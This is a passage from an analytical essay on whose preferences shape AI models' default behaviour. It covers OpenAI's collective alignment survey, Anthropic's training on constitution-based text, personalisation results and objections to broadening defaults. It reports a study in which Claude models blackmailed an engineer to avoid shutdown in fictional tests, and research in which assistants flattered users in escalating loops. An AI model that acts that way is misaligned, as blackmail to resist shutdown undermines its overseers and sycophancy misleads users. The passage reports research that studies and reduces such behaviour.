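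OpenAI has run a larger programme to compare public preferences with its *Model Spec*, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025, it described pilot studies with around 1,000 people. For *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Three of the replies were written to cover a range of opinions. Participants explained their choices, in their own language if they wished. GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec.

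People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty about uncertainty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model separately turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The researchers noticed things the automated process missed, including that participants would want an assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

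The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the document, and OpenAI points out that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. The model and the participants could therefore agree because they share assumptions that aren't in the document. An average can also hide a dissatisfied minority. If 5% of participants agreed with the rankings only half the time and the other 95% agreed 81.6% of the time, the overall figure would still be 80%. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later work.

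In Coyne's terms, the survey provided evidence about participants' preferences but gave them no authority. Company reviewers decided which proposals to accept, and the researchers did not go back to ask participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. One argument for keeping that control was that each participant judged single conversations, and someone who would like a more persuasive political answer in one of them may not have considered the effects of a company offering such answers to hundreds of millions of people. But if the company keeps control, it remains responsible for the defaults, even after surveying the public.

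OpenAI's account ends with changes to the document. It doesn't compare models before and after those changes, so it can't show whether the exercise altered what an assistant assumes about anyone. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says the company is still investing in this kind of public feedback. Anthropic describes its current constitution as the final authority on its vision for Claude, and says many people inside and outside the company contributed to it, as did several Claude models. Consulting outside contributors can improve a document, but it differs from having a representative group choose the principles.

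### Training text written to instil values

The best evidence that purpose-written text can get a model to act on a developer's principles comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional tests, where a model might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They used language models to write documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems acting well, then trained a pretrained model on these texts before ordinary chat training. In their best run, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few of the texts had anything to do with blackmail. In a separate run with a smaller model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

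They also compared several kinds of example answer. About 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a temptation much like those in the tests reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. In the most efficient set, a user, rather than the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave careful advice. Three million tokens of this worked about as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The most important step in producing the advice was having Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

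For assumptions about users, the equivalent might be documents about how differently people grieve, and replies in which the assistant explains why it didn't assume the user's religion. Nobody has shown that this would work. Blackmail is wrong for every user, so the lesson is always the same, but an assistant that assumes less has to respond differently to different people. A fair test would also include subjects missing from the training text, such as diet or raising children, because a model could learn not to assume a religion when offering condolences and still assume that everyone eats meat.

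Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives reason to expect that kind of narrow learning, cautioning that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote this seven months after the company published the more hopeful results. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that training close to the test improved the test score without improving the broader audit. It remains uncertain how often their better methods generalise. In OpenAI's experiments, invented documents about good and bad AIs had little effect on ordinary chat, which suggests that the answer depends heavily on the model and the later training.

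Such text doesn't broaden whose preferences count, however well it works, because Claude wrote and revised it to fit a constitution that Anthropic had approved. If the constitution contained a lopsided assumption about users, the same method would teach that assumption more effectively.

### Asking, personalising and offering alternatives

An assistant could avoid some of these difficulties by finding out what the user wants, although its default assumptions affect whether it asks. In the earlier example, a question was a fifth as bad as a wrong reply, so asking was worthwhile only when the chance of error was above 20%. If offering two short replies, one secular and one religious, is a tenth as bad as a wrong reply, it is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10%.

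| Assistant's starting split (secular : religious) | Its estimated chance of error | What it should do at first | What it should do after the hint about a church funeral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95:5 | 5%, then 14% | give one secular reply | offer both replies |
| 60:40 | 40%, then 33% | offer both replies | offer both replies |

In this example, offering both is less of a burden than asking, so the 60:40 assistant always prefers it. The burden of each depends on the request. Someone who wants a wedding toast will probably be glad to get two drafts, but a choice of condolences might seem cold to a person in mourning, and one gentle question could serve them better. The assistant can also offer only the alternatives it has thought of, and two kinds of sympathy won't help a user who wants practical help with a funeral.

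Training also has to reward asking clarifying questions, but the raters in Anthropic's early dataset tended to prefer direct advice. A developer might need to judge whole conversations, so that training rewards a question for the better reply that follows it.

Personalising saves the user effort once the assistant knows them, but PRISM-X suggests that what the assistant knows matters a great deal. Conversations averaged a rating of 52 out of 100 when the prompt gave only facts such as age, gender and employment. They averaged 59 when it summarised the person's stated preferences and earlier ratings, about the same as the original assistant with no information. The version tuned to the individual averaged 65. The two prompts were tested with different people, and a leading model would probably use a description better than these small ones did, but demographic facts clearly did not help here.

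Participants also found it more acceptable for an assistant to learn their preferences from what they deliberately say or rate (an average score of 74) than to infer them from things like demographics, chat history or psychological traits (53). When they described their ideal assistant, 42% mentioned wanting personalised guidance in 2023, and 50% did in 2025.

Even with personalisation, an assistant relies on its default in a first conversation, when a user has switched memory off, and when a user's circumstances have just changed. It also can't learn from someone's coding questions how they would want to be consoled. OpenAI has suggested that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting a different perspective. Users could then choose one, which would avoid guessing from their nationality. However, most people don't change their settings, and somebody would have to decide which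 default users start with.

### Objections to broadening the defaults

Some people's preferences are harmful, which complicates the aim of representing everyone. Preferences about how an assistant treats the person who holds them, such as wanting a condolence that mentions God, have a much stronger claim to be represented than preferences about how it treats others, such as wanting it to demean another religion. Coyne's authority role also has limits, because a panel that decides what counts as harmful still has to interpret the word reasonably. People will continue to disagree about where to draw the line, so a developer should state its restrictions openly and defend them as restrictions. A formula that reduces the weight of unusual choices is a poor substitute, because it treats a harmful view and an uncommon form of mourning alike.

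Another worry is that an assistant trained to please everybody will become bland. The theory partly supports this, since pooled training can favour an answer that many people rank second. PRISM-X offers modest evidence against it. Tuning on pooled feedback from dozens of countries made replies more specific and only 0.11 points less opinionated on the ten-point scale. However, those scores describe style. A reply can be detailed and warm and still avoid every subject on which users differ, and that avoidance may be why a condolence feels thin to a religious user.

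Broadening can also encourage stereotypes, if it leads an assistant to treat every Mexican user as Catholic. Demographic categories are useful for deciding whom to recruit and for checking whether an assistant serves some groups badly. Low agreement within groups and the poor results of demographic prompts indicate that the categories are much less useful for guessing what one person wants. A developer can use them for recruitment and checking without giving them to the assistant. The assistant should learn from a varied panel how widely people differ, so that it is less confident in its first guess.

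The hardest objection to answer is that people's immediate approval is a poor guide to what is good for them. A broader panel doesn't solve this. PRISM-X's participants were spread over 52 countries and still rewarded sycophancy on average. When the assistant flattered them more, they tended to become more agreeable in the next turn, and the assistant then flattered them more again. These effects were small, but the conversations were short. Kirk and colleagues cite other research in which sycophantic assistants made people less considerate towards others and repeated contact with companionable assistants led to emotional attachment.

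A bereaved person might well give the highest rating to an assistant that agrees with everything they say and presents itself as a friend. Whether that assistant helps them over the following months is more a question of fact than of preference, so Coyne's scheme calls for evidence from people with relevant knowledge and from following users over time. PRISM-X required participants to talk to the four versions for at least two minutes on each subject, which was long enough to judge whether a reply was comforting but too short to discover whether they would come to rely on the assistant.
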